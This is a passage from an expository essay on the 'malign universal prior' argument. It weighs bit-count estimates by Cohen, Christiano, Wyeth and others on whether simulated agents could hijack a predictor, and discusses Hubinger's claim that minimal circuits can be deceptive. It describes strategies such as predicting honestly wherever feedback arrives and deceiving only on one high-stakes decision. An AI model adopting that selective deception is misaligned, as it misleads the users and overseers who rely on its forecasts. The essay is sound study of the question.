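| 1,020 bits | 1 to about a million | 0.0001% |

A difference of twenty bits in a thousand thus moves the probability of the false bit from nearly 1 to nearly 0. The weights of different agent hypotheses also add up. If a thousand of them, each 1,010 bits long, output the same false bit, their combined weight nearly equals that of the intended hypothesis, and the false bit gets a probability of 49 per cent.

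The stakes determine how much weight the agents need to change the user's action. Suppose acting earns 1 if the next bit is a 1 and loses a million if it is a 0, while doing nothing earns 0. If the next bit will be a 1 and the agents want to prevent the action, they output a 0. The user then acts only if the agent hypothesis is at least 20 bits longer than the intended one. At 15 bits longer, it gives the 0 a probability of only 0.003 per cent, but that is enough to stop the user. The agents need much more weight to lure the user into a disastrous action. They would have to output a 1 when the next bit will be a 0, and their hypothesis would have to be at least 20 bits shorter than the intended one.

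### Why the record gives no warning

More data before the decision wouldn't help, because the agents reproduce those data correctly. According to a comment below *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, attackers would presumably make their hypothesis diverge only late, so a long period of passive observation would not expose it.

Xu argues that the later departure does not make the agent hypothesis longer. *Switch* is longer because it contains an instruction to change its output, which an agent hypothesis does not contain. The agent hypothesis's program specifies a universe and a read-out rule, and the agents work out when to depart. The program would need the same text if they intended to be honest forever.

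The agents' intentions still affect how much weight the false prediction gets. Christiano supposes that some agents would go on giving accurate predictions. If the simulated universe includes random events and half of its possible histories lead to such agents, then half the weight of the program that simulates it supports the true bit. The false prediction therefore loses half its weight, or one bit.

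This is consistent with the error bound, which limits the predictor's total loss but not when the loss occurs. If the agent hypothesis takes 990 bits, the predictor has lost about 990 of its 1,000 bits by the time of the decision, and the false prediction uses up the other 10. The agents can deceive this user only once with that hypothesis, but that is enough because the user has only one high-stakes decision.

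### Yudkowsky's earlier version

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, describes a related danger in *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*. He imagines a remote superintelligence that runs many simulations of AIs like ours. If our AI can't tell itself apart from the simulated ones, and there are far more of them than real ones, it may conclude that it is probably in a simulation. The superintelligence can then change what the AI believes about the causes of its observations. For example, an AI designed to obey whoever is typing on its keyboard might conclude that the superintelligence is producing the keystrokes.

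The page, last edited in March 2016, credits Christiano with noticing the security problem and Rolf Nelson with an earlier, less general suggestion. In Yudkowsky's version, unlike Christiano's, the false explanation gets its weight from the number of simulated copies, so the AI must treat itself as equally likely to be any of them. A universal predictor gives weight to short programs. In the discussion on Arbital, the website that hosted the page, Christiano pointed out that AIXI doesn't count copies in this way. Its mixture also includes predictors that reject the simulation argument, and some of these are quite simple.

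In *We can imagine two regimes*, part of the same discussion, Christiano (2015) considers an AI whose beliefs about simulations cause only a few errors. People can limit the total damage by correcting each error, but only if a few errors can't do great harm. This condition is hard to meet, because the errors could occur in every prediction system at once and persist until somebody intervened. Consulting several predictors won't protect the decision of a user with one camera if the predictors all share the same agent hypothesis, because they will all be wrong together.

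### Which premises are mathematical

The mathematical results don't depend on what any civilisation is like. They establish that the mixture includes every computable universe with every computable read-out rule, that only description length affects their starting weights, and that data on which two hypotheses agree can't change their relative weight. They also establish the formula for the odds and the average advantage of predicting with $q$.

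The rest of the argument is informed guesswork about civilisations nobody has observed. Simple cellular automata can produce complicated behaviour, and some can carry out any computation, but this doesn't show that intelligent life would arise in them without help. Nobody knows whether such life could control a place that a short rule samples. There is also no evidence about how often civilisations would try, or how many bits would separate the streams that matter from the others.

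It is unclear why the agents would want to influence the user's predictions, since they can't causally affect the user. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, suggests that they might care about what happens in all computable universes. They would also have to treat the mere fact that a predictor elsewhere reasons about their choice as a reason to act. Christiano expects many people to disagree with the argument mainly over this question of decision theory. Wyeth has come to give the argument some credence but still has many reservations.

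Rarity is a smaller obstacle for the agents than impossibility. If only one civilisation in a thousand makes the attempt, the agent hypotheses lose a factor of a thousand, or about 10 bits. But *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* points out that no program can simulate a user who consults the exact universal prior, since nobody can compute it. If the agents also can't find an approximation good enough to predict what such users will see and do, no agent hypothesis will match the camera's record up to the decision, and the bits it would have saved are irrelevant. Someone who thinks there is an even chance of this is unsure whether the argument works at all. Adding one bit to the length of the agent hypothesis would misrepresent that uncertainty, because if the argument works, the odds in the table stay the same.

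LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments*, a forum page that collects variations on the argument, lists a weaker form that Vlad Mikulik published as a clarification in 2018. This form requires only that, for *some* strings, a program containing a reasoner who chooses to output the string is shorter than the program that would naturally generate it. The program could specify the reasoner directly instead of simulating a universe in which it evolves. Strings that follow the camera's record and then depart from it are plausible candidates, because the program that would naturally generate them has to include the departure.

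This weaker form is easier to believe, but it doesn't imply that the false continuation outweighs the true one. Agents could account for nearly all of the false continuation's weight, and it could still be a million times less probable than the true one. A probability that small would be harmless for most bets, but it would be enough to stop a user whose possible loss is ten million times the possible gain.

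## Estimating how much weight those hypotheses have

Christiano's premises allow the agent hypotheses to have a thousand times the combined weight of all the hypotheses that predict the true bit, or a billionth of it. Each step of his argument adds or saves an unknown number of bits. Several people have tried to estimate the total, but their estimates differ by far more than the roughly twenty bits that would change the user's decision.

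### What the agents could know about their output

In 2021 Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, argued that agents inside a computation know too little about its output to control it. He imagines a reference machine that computes on several work tapes and writes its results to an output tape it can't read. The agents live in the computation on the work tapes, so nothing on the output tape can affect them.

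One of Cohen's examples is a machine with 10 internal states that reads one bit from each of three tapes, which makes 80 possible situations. In each situation the machine writes a 0, writes a 1 or writes nothing. His prior gives equal weight to all $3^{80}$ sets of output instructions. Agents who had worked out everything about their machine except these instructions would therefore still lack about 127 bits of information, however intelligent they were.

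He also doubts that the output would come from somewhere the agents could easily control. They care mainly about the case in which their program predicts the user's world well enough to have a large weight. Such a program is probably among the shortest that print that output. If the output came from a simple, isolated spot, a shorter program could probably print it without computing the rest of their world. The agents should therefore expect the output to depend on the most complicated features of their civilisation. If only one inhabitant in a thousand cared about the universal prior, the other 999 probably wouldn't let that one reshape those features.

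Christiano replied that the intended hypothesis has the same difficulty, because it needs a long read-out rule for the camera. The relevant comparison is between the total weight of rules that read the camera and the total weight of rules that read something the agents control. The agents only need to guess the simplest rules, and they can ignore any they can't influence.

He illustrates this with the Game of Life, a cellular automaton. To read a data set from a hard drive in that world, a rule would have to follow a moving pattern of cells and decode its magnetisation, which requires knowing the drive's design. Agents could instead write the same data into one cell over consecutive steps, and a much shorter rule could then read it.

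The agents' uncertainty about 0s and 1s matters even less. If they encode the camera's record but the rule reads every 1 as a 0, the program prints the record with its bits flipped, and the first observed bit eliminates it. This halves the agents' weight, but the intended hypothesis must also use one bit to specify which camera signal counts as a 1, so its weight is halved too.

Christiano's reply shows that ignorance of the output carries a penalty in bits but doesn't rule out control. It doesn't show that the penalty is small. He concedes that the camera has two advantages. It exists earlier in history, and its world has less going on, so a rule such as "find an interesting structure and read it" would reach it more easily. He considers both advantages minor but gives no calculation to support that.

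### Cohen's estimates

The agents' main advantage comes from aiming only at streams that precede important decisions. Cohen then compared them with another rival, a program he proposed that makes the same selection without any agents. It searches possible worlds for streams on which someone will base an important decision, and prints one of them. No agent chooses what it prints, so there is no motive to depart from the true stream at the decisive step.

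Both programs must still single out this camera's stream from the other important ones, which takes the same number of bits in each case. Cohen estimated how many bits the rest requires. His ranges are 50 per cent intervals for what his own estimate would be if he spent an hour on it.

| Step | Estimate in bits | Range in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Agents emerge | 18 | 10–50 |
| The program has not yet printed anything | 18 | 10–30 |
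| The agents guess correctly how to control the output | 40 | 18–150 |
| They decide to imitate important streams | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to deceive | 5 | 1–12 |
| **Total for the agents** | **96** | **47–277** |
| **A program that picks out important streams directly** | **30** | **18–100** |

The totals are sums of Cohen's rows. The agents need 66 bits more than the direct program, so they have about $10^{-20}$ of its weight. Cohen later lowered the third row to 25 bits, with a range of 15 to 60. That reduces the agents' total to 81 bits and raises their relative weight to about $4\times10^{-16}$, which is still negligible for almost any bet.

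These figures are less reassuring about the intended hypothesis. Suppose aiming at important streams saves 270 bits, as in the earlier example. The intended hypothesis takes 1,000 bits, the agent hypothesis $1{,}000-270+96=826$, and the direct program 760. The agents would outweigh the intended hypothesis by 174 bits, and only the direct program would prevent them from manipulating the forecast. On Cohen's estimates, the user's safety therefore depends heavily on the last row of the table.

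The ranges are also wide enough to reverse the result. If every estimate for the agents is at the bottom of its range and the one for the direct program is at the top, the agents need 47 bits and the direct program needs 100, a difference of 53 in the agents' favor. At the other extreme, the agents need 259 bits more than the direct program. Cohen describes his ranges as fairly correlated, which makes a reversal less likely if all six errors go in the same direction, because the agents still need 29 more bits when every estimate is at its lowest and 177 more when every estimate is at its highest. A reversal requires him to have overestimated the bits the agents need and underestimated the bits the direct program needs, and Christiano thinks he did both.

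The agents can't improve their position by choosing fewer targets. If they aim at only one in every 128 important streams, they save 7 bits on each target, but the chance that this camera is a target falls to 1 in 128. If many civilisations choose different targets, about one in 128 of them will choose this camera, and counting only those civilisations cancels the 7-bit saving.

### Christiano's objection to the comparison

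Christiano objected that the first three rows describe the agents' program inefficiently. The program could search many worlds for a kind of pattern that agents trying to influence the prior would build, rather than compute one world whose inhabitants must guess the read-out rule. Cohen's direct program also searches many worlds, so the comparison depends on which search has the shorter description, the direct program's search for streams that matter to somebody's decision or the agents' program's search for the pattern that agents could most easily produce on purpose.

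Christiano thinks it extremely likely that the second is shorter. Cohen's first impression was that their lengths are within 8 to 15 bits of each other. He pointed out that a search for beacons needs extra instructions for choosing between conflicting beacons and for turning a physical object into a string of bits.

Suppose that the search for beacons takes 8 to 15 bits fewer than the direct program's 30, or 15 to 22 bits. Adding Cohen's 15 bits for the decision to imitate important streams and 5 for the decision to deceive brings the agents' total to 35 to 42 bits, which is 5 to 12 more than the direct program. But Christiano argues that the search largely avoids the 15 bits, because the civilisations that build such beacons are mostly those that have already decided to influence the prior. Without those 15 bits, the agents need 20 to 27, which is 3 to 10 fewer than the direct program. The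 gap was previously 66 bits, but now its sign depends on whether those 15 bits are included.

The estimate for the direct program is just as uncertain. The program has to contain a description of the universal prior to recognise who is using it. Christiano expects this description to be long, since even in a simple programming language, an interpreter for that language is far longer than the simplest universes one can write in it. Cohen answers that agents would face the same overhead. Advanced life exists only in worlds that can support general computation, so he expects worlds that organise themselves into simple computations to be at least as common as worlds that organise themselves into life.

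Christiano guesses that the agents' starting weight is more than one in a million or one in a billion, once the prior is restricted to programs that do anything interesting. That is less than 20 or 30 bits. The first four rows of Cohen's table cover the same quantity and add up to 91 bits, so the two estimates differ by a factor of at least $2^{61}$. Neither Christiano nor Cohen derived his figure from an actual universe or program.

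### How often civilisations would try

Part of this gap is a disagreement about motives. Cohen's last two rows for the agents add up to 20 bits, so he expects about one civilisation in a million to attempt the deception. He assigns 5 of those bits to the decision to deceive because he thinks 31 out of 32 civilisations that try to control their output would do so to survive. They might believe that someone is running their world for its predictions and would stop after a wrong one. Christiano replied that nobody has to be running it, since the user only reasons about what such programs would print. He called one in a million surprisingly low but not totally indefensible.

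He also argued that a civilisation could use fewer resources on average by leaving the attempt to chance. If it commits to trying with a probability of 1 per cent, its expected resource use falls by a factor of 100 and its hypothesis loses only about 7 bits. Cohen objected that the expected benefit falls by the same factor.

Christiano answers that influence is not proportional to weight. If the agents have 1,000 times the weight of the intended hypothesis, they control 99.9 per cent of the forecast, and halving their weight leaves them with 99.8 per cent. This is correct when the agents are far ahead, but if the weights start out equal, halving the agents' weight reduces their share from 50 to 33 per cent. The attempt therefore loses the agents little influence only if they already dominate, and whether they do is the point in dispute.

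### Why Wyeth changed his mind

Wyeth, who has worked with Hutter on predictors that are part of the world they predict, had been a sceptic for a different reason. He thought that if a universal predictor gives significant weight to the possibility that simulators control its observations, everyone else should too, and the simulators' influence is not an error. He explains in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* why he partly gave up this view in 2025, after talking with several researchers at a conference, especially Sam Eisenstat.

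He was persuaded because the universal prior doesn't assume that it is running on a computer, so it can't include the anthropic update that the agents make. A person who consults a predictor knows that its data come from a sensor somebody built. The prior doesn't include that information, so under it the data could just as well come from the inside of a star or a random cloud of dust. It therefore gives a low probability to something the user already knew, and this increases the weight of the agent hypotheses.

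Wyeth also argues that the agents' advantage can't be large. Their universe produces intelligent life that fills it, so a program that computes their physics needs few further bits to specify what intelligence is. An honest hypothesis could therefore compute that universe, take its inhabitants as examples of intelligence, and look for something similar in the user's world. Specifying "a place with intelligence" this way takes at most slightly more bits than specifying the agents' physics, so the agents save at most slightly more bits than their own hypothesis needs for that physics.

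This limit is useful but loose. Nobody knows how long a rule for recognising intelligence from examples would be. The agents also select for more than intelligence, since they want streams that people feed to a universal predictor before important decisions. An excess of only 20 bits would decide the forecast.

### Two worlds with the same physics

*Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* quotes a version by Wei Dai, a cryptographer, that removes the difference in physics altogether. Suppose that the user's world and the agents' world obey the same laws $P$ and differ only in their starting conditions. The agents have colonised their universe and built a trillion physical copies of the user's planet, each with hidden nanobots that can interfere with crucial events. The descriptions of the real camera and of one copy are then

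$$K(P)+K(\text{user's start}\mid P)+K(\text{camera's place})$$

$$K(P)+K(\text{agents' start}\mid P)+K(\text{copy's place})$$

The first terms are identical, and Wei Dai sees no reason for the others to differ much. Each copy then has roughly the weight of the original, and a trillion copies outweigh it by about 40 bits. This version also avoids Cohen's objection, because the agents don't need to guess an unusual output channel. A rule that reads the camera in the real world would also read the camera in a copy if it pointed to the copy's location.

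The 40 bits depend on how the program points to a copy. If it gives coordinates in space and time, every extra copy adds another address at which a program finds the camera's record, so the combined weight grows with the number of copies. However, a universe large enough to hold a trillion planets needs longer coordinates, which reduces the weight of each copy. If the program instead gives a number, as in "the 500-billionth copy", naming one copy out of a trillion takes about 40 bits, so the combined weight is about the same as for a single copy. Wyeth makes a related point in the comments, denying that a trillion simulations give a trillion times the weight of one.

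Wei Dai's version also requires that civilisations like the user's fairly often become civilisations like the agents'. If one in a million does, the agents lose 20 of their 40 bits. Dai anticipates the objection that the copies would drop out of the mixture once the agents interfered with them. He answers that the agents could abandon a copy after interfering and use the resources to build a new one that matches the original up to the present.

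Wyeth lists the conditions that the agents' world must meet for the argument to work. It must be simple, and life must evolve there without the program specifying it, because a program that could specify intelligence directly could use the same description to find the user. Life should also appear early, since a late moment may take many bits to describe. The agents must have a lot of computing power and must care about influencing other mathematical worlds, though Wyeth suspects that caring about this is a philosophical mistake. They may also have to coordinate with the inhabitants of rival worlds that they can't fully predict.

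The timing requirement is probably the weakest of these demands, because a read-out rule could wait for a short signal that would never occur naturally and start reading only when the inhabitants produce it. The demand for suitable motives is harder to assess because there is no evidence about it. Wyeth concludes that the argument has no obvious logical flaw, but guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign "in practice".

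### Whether moments for intervention run out

That guess rests partly on a counting argument. Wyeth assumes that the agents intervene only at moments with short descriptions. There are about a million descriptions shorter than 20 bits, so they can pick out at most about a million moments. A camera that delivers ten million bits a second produces a trillion bits in about 28 hours, and by then at most one bit in a million has come at such a moment. Wyeth infers that the predictor eventually learns that it is not in the kind of simulation that gets interrupted.

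The count is correct, but the user isn't concerned with a typical bit. "The first time someone relies on this predictor for a high-stakes decision" is a short description that picks out the step that matters. Xu argued that the agents' program doesn't need to contain this description. Wyeth concedes that description lengths grow so slowly that fear of interference could affect the predictor for many years, particularly around important moments.

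How quickly the predictor learns to discount the agents' hypothesis depends on how often the agents would have intervened. If the hypothesis gives an intervention a probability of one half at each important moment, every such moment that passes without one halves its weight relative to the intended hypothesis. A lead of 20 bits then disappears after 20 such moments. If the probability is only 1 in 1,000, each uneventful moment reduces the lead by about 0.0014 bits, but the threat to any one forecast is correspondingly small. If the agents wait for one particular decision, their hypothesis loses no weight before then.

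The counting argument therefore offers protection to someone who makes many important decisions and can survive the first few errors, but none to someone who makes only one. This distinction also matters to a dispute in the comments on Wyeth's post. One commenter relied on the error bound to keep a predictor well behaved. Another objected that a hypothesis with goals could choose when to make its few errors, and offered "maybe" $400 for a post explaining why the bound rules this out. The bound alone doesn't rule it out, because it limits the number of errors but not their timing.

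### How unusual the user is

Two other posts in LessWrong's collection of arguments about malign priors discuss considerations that Cohen and Wyeth treat only briefly. Charlie Steiner began his August 2022 post expecting to show that the prior isn't malign, because there seemed to be too many complicated worlds to manipulate and too few simple ones to manipulate them, but he changed his mind after making his estimates.

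Steiner compares two explanations of everything an observer has seen. The natural explanation first describes the whole universe, which may take only a few hundred bits, whereas describing the Earth directly might take around $10^{51}$ bits, one for each electron. The explanation then adds the observer's architecture, which he estimates at under a few thousand bits for a simple computer, and a code that picks out this observer from all others with the same architecture. The manipulators' explanation consists of a universe, a read-out rule and a code for their target. Steiner expects the universes to be about equally complex and the read-out rules to differ only a little, so the comparison depends mostly on the lengths of the codes.

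The natural explanation has to specify the user among all similar observers, while the manipulators only have to specify the user among those who consult the universal prior. This saves the manipulators 50 bits if one similar observer in $2^{50}$ consults it. If all of them do, the manipulators save nothing, and a typical user is probably safe. The user most at risk is the first in a universe to find such a predictor and base a high-stakes decision on it.

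By this reasoning, the same forecast becomes safer as more people rely on similar ones, provided that their decisions matter about equally. The costly camera decision is also a likely target if few others consult such a predictor. Steiner was about 85 per cent confident in his analysis, but he considered the problem mostly a curiosity because nobody has an exact universal predictor and he doubted that the effect would carry over to approximations.

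A reader questioned whether a universe with enough computing power to simulate others could be simple. Steiner answered that simple laws can contain arbitrarily long computations, because a short program can run every other program in turn, a little at a time. The reader accepted this but replied that the agents' computation must finish before the place where the rule starts reading. Specifying a place that late may take many more bits, and neither of them estimated how many.

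### Competition between the agents

X4vier published the older post, "Weak arguments against the universal prior being malign", in June 2018. One of its arguments was that the agents would find their output channel awkward to use. Christiano replied, as he later did to Cohen, that the camera is awkward to read as well. X4vier answered that specifying the channel accounts for nearly all the length of the intended hypothesis, so the agents win only if their channel is much shorter to specify. Christiano agreed that the agents need an advantage and said they have one because they can choose the least awkward channel and aim at important decisions and particular reference machines.

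X4vier also doubted that the reward would justify the effort. To find their targets, the agents would have to simulate many universes, and they would then compete with countless others who had opposite aims. They might prefer to use those resources on happy copies of themselves. Christiano replied that, in equilibrium, manipulators would hold most of the weight. If few civilisations manipulate the prior, each one that does gains a lot of influence, so more will join in until there is so much competition that the reward no longer justifies the effort. X4vier ended up agreeing.

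The equilibrium argument assumes that influence is worth the resources it takes until manipulators are in the majority. If it takes more resources, or if few civilisations value the influence at all, they stop joining earlier. The argument also doesn't establish what a predictor controlled by rivals would forecast. If agent hypotheses have 1,000 times the weight of all others and that weight is split evenly between 0 and 1, the predictor gives each bit a probability close to 0.5. This forecast is useless, even though nobody has steered the user towards a particular bit. Christiano expects the agents to reach a bargain early in their history and act together, though he describes his confidence in such bargains as a minority view.

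### What each side would have to prove

All these arguments are about one ratio. Take the hypotheses that have predicted the whole record with certainty, and divide the weight of those that now predict the false bit by the weight of those that predict the true one:

$$R=\frac{\sum_{\text{false bit}}2^{-K(\nu)}}{\sum_{\text{true bit}}2^{-K(\nu)}}$$

Christiano's claim that agents probably make up the largest part of the prior requires $R$ to be above 1 whenever they choose to deceive. A sceptic has to show more than that $R$ is below 1, because with the earlier stakes of 1 against a million, the agents can stop the user from acting on a true 1 unless $R$ is below about one in a million. Cohen's point estimates put $R$ well below that threshold, but the versions of his comparison in which the two searches are within 15 bits of each other leave it above.

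Proving that $R$ is large requires a lower limit on the top sum and an upper limit on the bottom one, and proving that it is small requires the reverse. A lower limit is easier to establish, because a single short program is enough. Yet nobody has written a program whose inhabitants reproduce a user's record, or written Cohen's direct program and counted its bits. An upper limit requires a proof that no collection of short programs adds up to more, and there is no general method for finding such a proof, because no algorithm can compute description lengths.

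Anyone giving such a proof would also have to specify the reference machine, because a machine can be designed to make $R$ as large or as small as one likes. Nobody has proved a useful upper or lower bound on $R$ for the ordinary machines people would choose.

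## Whether the argument reaches predictors with limited computation

The ratio $R$ describes a predictor that nobody can run. A real user consults an approximation, and agents who want to deceive that user can use only their own world's computing power to work out what the approximation will do. In an August 2024 question on LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued that because of this limit, the agents can't study anyone who uses the exact universal prior, which they can influence, and may have no influence over the approximations used by people they can study.

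### Slow worlds and fast predictors

A predictor built for practical use has a deadline, and some programs will still be running when it arrives. The builder would rather lose slow programs than fast ones, so a practical prior will probably favour speed. According to nostalgebraist, approximations therefore depart from the ideal systematically, in a direction that puts the agents at a disadvantage, because their program has to simulate a universe until life evolves there and then calculate what happens in the users' worlds.

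Suppose the agents' program needs $2^{300}$ steps before it prints its first bit. A speed prior then divides the program's weight by $2^{300}$. This 300-bit penalty outweighs the 270 bits that the program saved in the earlier example because the agents aimed at important streams. The intended hypothesis also loses weight if it computes physics from the beginning of the universe, but a program that computes the user's world inside another world will usually be even slower.

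Agents' simulations of their users also fall behind the agents' own world. If the user's predictor might run the agents' program, a faithful simulation of the user contains a copy of the agents' world, which contains another simulation, and so on. Every level spends time computing galaxies and programs irrelevant to the decision. Suppose the agents' world needs 1,000 steps to advance the copy by one step. If the read-out rule samples a cell at step $T$, the agents see the copy reach step $T$ only at step $1{,}000T$ of their own history, too late to change the cell.

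They could try to predict the rest without simulating it. They can easily guess that a rule will keep sampling the same place. But to know which bit they want to put there, they have to forecast the user's world far into the future, which nostalgebraist considers much harder.

Another, more general doubt is whether one candidate in a search can steer the search. If an agent could work out what a predictor would conclude from all its hypotheses, the user could consult that agent and delete the other hypotheses. Christiano's argument therefore requires a gap between the power needed to run a predictor and the power needed to understand one well enough to manipulate it. nostalgebraist accepted that such a gap might exist but had seen no version of the argument that established it.

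### Knowing enough to manipulate

A commenter replied that such gaps are common. For example, if a government recruits ten experts to advise it on a decision, one of them can guess which signals the government will use to decide whom to trust, and where the other nine are weak. This expert can exploit both without creating a second government and hiring copies of the other experts. Someone objected that the other nine can make the same guesses. The commenter answered that this is a game in which everyone moves at once, and that players can clearly do well in such games even though each has to think about the others' thinking.

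Another participant suggested that agents might not need simulations at all. If several people know different facts about a pyramid and each tries to find its volume, someone good at geometry can work out who will find the exact answer and who will find only upper and lower limits, without knowing how any of them think. Agents might reason in the same way about which worlds have short descriptions and which predictors their inhabitants would build. The lag would then disappear, because no copy would have to catch up with the original. The participant called this speculative. The analogy also assumes that everyone is perfectly skilled, whereas a bounded predictor makes mistakes that depend on the details of how it works.

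The commenter answered that an agent hypothesis must predict more efficiently than the predictor that contains it. If the predictor already made the best possible use of its computing power, no hypothesis could gain weight through greater efficiency, and the agents could not gain influence over its predictions. Predictors that people build are rarely that efficient. The commenter also denied that all good induction favours fast computation, since physicists accept theories whose consequences take an enormous amount of computing to work out.

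Even with these replies, the original scenario of a civilisation inside a program doesn't apply to a bounded predictor. A commenter on *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* imagines checking one program per atom in every Planck time (about $10^{-43}$ seconds) until the heat death of the universe. Even this search would get no further than programs of about 800 bits. A universe that the user's computer can't finish computing also can't affect a forecast made by running programs. But a bounded predictor could contain a compact program that reasons well, or could itself reach conclusions about distant agents by reasoning about them. The replies make both possibilities plausible by analogy but don't show that either occurs.

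### Whether small errors stay small

The same commenter defended using an idealised model, arguing that theorists often solve a simple version of a problem and then correct for its largest differences from reality. Programmers do this when they use a worst-case running time to predict a typical one. One could likewise assume that the agents approximate the universal prior well and leave the details for later. nostalgebraist replied that only some idealisations can be corrected in this way, and took the distinction from perturbation theory, the branch of applied mathematics that studies how a small change affects a problem with a known solution.

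Two small changes to one equation show the difference. The equation $x-1=0$ has the solution 1. If we change it to $x-1+\varepsilon=0$ and set $\varepsilon$ to 0.001, the solution moves to 0.999. Mathematicians call such a problem *regular*, because a small change has a small effect. Now suppose we change the equation to

$$\varepsilon x^2+x-1=0$$

One solution is again about 0.999, but there is now another near −1,001, which moves further away as $\varepsilon$ gets smaller. This problem is *singular*, and solving it for $\varepsilon=0$ does not reveal the extra solution. nostalgebraist's example is the thin layer of air next to an aeroplane's wing, which takes up almost none of the space around the wing, but nobody can predict the forces on the wing without accounting for it.

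nostalgebraist thinks the malign prior argument is a singular problem. If agents could compute the universal prior exactly, the prior they reasoned about would be the same one that contains them. Agents with an approximation have to reason about users whose approximation may contain agents with a still coarser one, and so on. What happens at the top depends on the whole series. Suppose each level adds an error of 0.01 to its forecast. If an error at one level causes an error half as large at the level above, the errors at the top add up to at most 0.02. If it causes one twice as large, an error only seven levels down can make the top forecast worthless. nostalgebraist didn't claim to know how the series behaves, and also doubted that agents in a computable world could make the error at any level small.

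The commenter thought, without much confidence, that the problem was probably regular. A chess program has to account for what its opponent expects it to do, but it can play quite well while treating moves deep in its search as random. Reflective oracles also give consistent answers to programs that query them about each other.

A third participant objected that consistency might prevent the agents from sending a message. If they read the oracle's prediction of what they will write and then write the opposite, the only consistent prediction is a coin flip, as with the pipe operators. If they write whatever the oracle predicts, many predictions are consistent and the agents don't control which one the oracle gives. The commenter answered that the consistent messages may be few. If only two out of $2^{100}$ possible messages are consistent, 99 of the 100 bits are settled. Both agreed that the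 question needs a formal model, which neither had.

### Error bounds for a cut-off search

Commenters on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* argued about an easier-to-analyse predictor that gives equal weight to all programs of exactly $N$ bits and allows each a fixed running time. A program that reads only its first 1,000 bits appears $2^{N-1000}$ times, once for every way of filling in the remaining bits, so programs with short descriptions still get more weight. One commenter defended this predictor by citing the error bound, and another criticised it.

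The critic argued that the time limit usually excludes our own universe, because computing it takes far too long. The programs that remain are not theories of the world in the usual sense. The search might instead find a more efficient predictor with its own prior, and perhaps its own goals. The defender doubted this, because if an inner predictor succeeds by running some other program, that program will almost always be shorter on its own. The critic replied that describing a moderately complicated world can take more bits than describing a predictor that can learn about it.

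Either could be right, depending on how well the inner prior suits the world. Suppose the cut-off allows the intended hypothesis, which takes 1,000 bits. An inner predictor takes 300 bits to describe and loses another 600 while it learns about the camera, for a total of 900. It comes out 100 bits ahead only because its prior saves 400 bits of learning, which is more than the 300 bits needed to describe the predictor. If its prior were no better than the outer one, it would lose about 1,000 bits while learning and finish about 300 bits behind.

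With a lead of 100 bits, the inner predictor can give the true bit a probability of 1/10,000 seven times before its weight falls below that of the intended hypothesis. The outer predictor's total loss stays within the limit. The defender also conceded that the guarantee covers only programs that only print predictions, whereas a program on real hardware might interfere with the machine.

However, the critic hasn't shown that a cut-off search would find an inner predictor with goals, and the limit on total error doesn't settle whether it would.

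A review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* tries to use the same kind of guarantee more carefully. The reviewer argues that agents can't keep any influence over a universal predictor that has seen enough data before the first question, because using that influence would make their predictions worse than the best program's. The guarantee fails if the world contains the predictor or reacts to its forecasts. The reviewer therefore expects the problem of malign agents to disappear once predictors have a good way to handle being part of the world.

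A reply describes a simpler way for the agents to keep their influence: they can predict honestly wherever the user will learn the truth and deceive only on important decisions without feedback. The reviewer liked this formulation and concluded that the user needs training examples with known answers for every class of decisions that a hypothesis could recognise. The reply's author added that even known answers don't help if the system fails catastrophically on the first example of its kind. The high-stakes camera decision is such a case, since the true bit arrives only after the user has acted.

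### Whether the smallest circuit can deceive

If the agents' weakness is that they are slow, a user might try selecting hypotheses only for how little computation they need. To examine this approach, Christiano (2018) asked in *Open question* whether the smallest Boolean circuit (a fixed network of simple logical gates) that solves a problem could be a "daemon". A daemon has its own goals and solves the problem only because doing so serves them.

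Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit that solves a problem couldn't be a daemon. A daemon spends gates on working out whether it should predict well, so a circuit that predicted well without making that decision would be smaller. The obvious way to prove this is to show how to turn any daemon into a smaller circuit that solves the same problem. But cryptography could mix a daemon's parts together so thoroughly that no efficient procedure could do this.

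In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, Hubinger (2019) argued that the smallest circuit that performs well on average over a collection of tasks can be deceptive if two assumptions hold. The first is that, for some collection of tasks, this circuit searches for a good policy and then runs it, as people do when they train an image classifier because they can't write one by hand. The second is that the search finds a deceptive policy on at least one of these tasks.

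He then combines the tasks into one, which picks an original task at random and continues as that task would. A circuit's performance on the combined task equals its average performance on the originals, so the same circuit is the smallest for both. Whenever the combined task picks the bad case, this circuit finds and runs the deceptive policy. The circuit has no wasted gates, but it searches for policies that are easy to find and perform well, and these need not be small or fast.

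One commenter noticed that the proof uses no property of deception, so it would work for any other property. The commenter also pointed out that the proof shows that two open problems are equivalent, one about a collection of tasks and one about a single task. Whether deception occurs therefore depends on Hubinger's assumptions.

Another commenter questioned the assumption about search, suggesting that the smallest circuit might contain the right policy for each task, perhaps as a lookup table. Hubinger replied that the table grows with the number of tasks, while a learning procedure doesn't. For example, if each stored policy takes 1,000 gates and a learning procedure takes 10 million, the table is smaller only if there are fewer than 10,000 tasks. This reply depends on counting gates, because a circuit has to contain the whole table, whereas a fast program may need to read only one entry.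 The commenter accepted that tables can become too large but still expected good shortcuts to beat a search.

A speed penalty therefore works well against a hypothesis that computes a universe before it prints anything useful. It also counts against a policy that keeps checking whether it is time to deceive. It doesn't exclude a fast learning procedure or guarantee anything about what that procedure learns. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* adds that a universe whose inhabitants develop very quickly might still outweigh the alternatives.

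A strong penalty can also make the predictor worse. *Distillation of How Likely is Deceptive Alignment*, a summary of a later and partly speculative argument by Hubinger, agrees that deceptive models are slower than honest ones, but rejects a bias towards less computation because the resulting models probably couldn't compete on performance. Similarly, a penalty strong enough to remove the agents may also remove the only accurate explanation of what the user's camera records.

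### An oracle that concludes it is in a simulation

Some versions of the argument need no universal prior. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, imagines an Oracle, a superintelligent AI that honestly predicts what people will observe. In this scenario, humanity's alien neighbours are demanding territory. People ask the Oracle how likely the President is to approve, ten years from now, of how they handled the crisis if they go to war, and how likely if they give in.

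By any normal calculation, war is the better choice. Humans would almost certainly win, and the demands are costly and unjust. But the Oracle reasons further:

1. Decisions this important are rare in the real world, while simulations of an Oracle facing one are cheap, because they need to include only the Oracle and its observations. There could be millions of simulated cases for each real one, so the Oracle is probably in a simulation.
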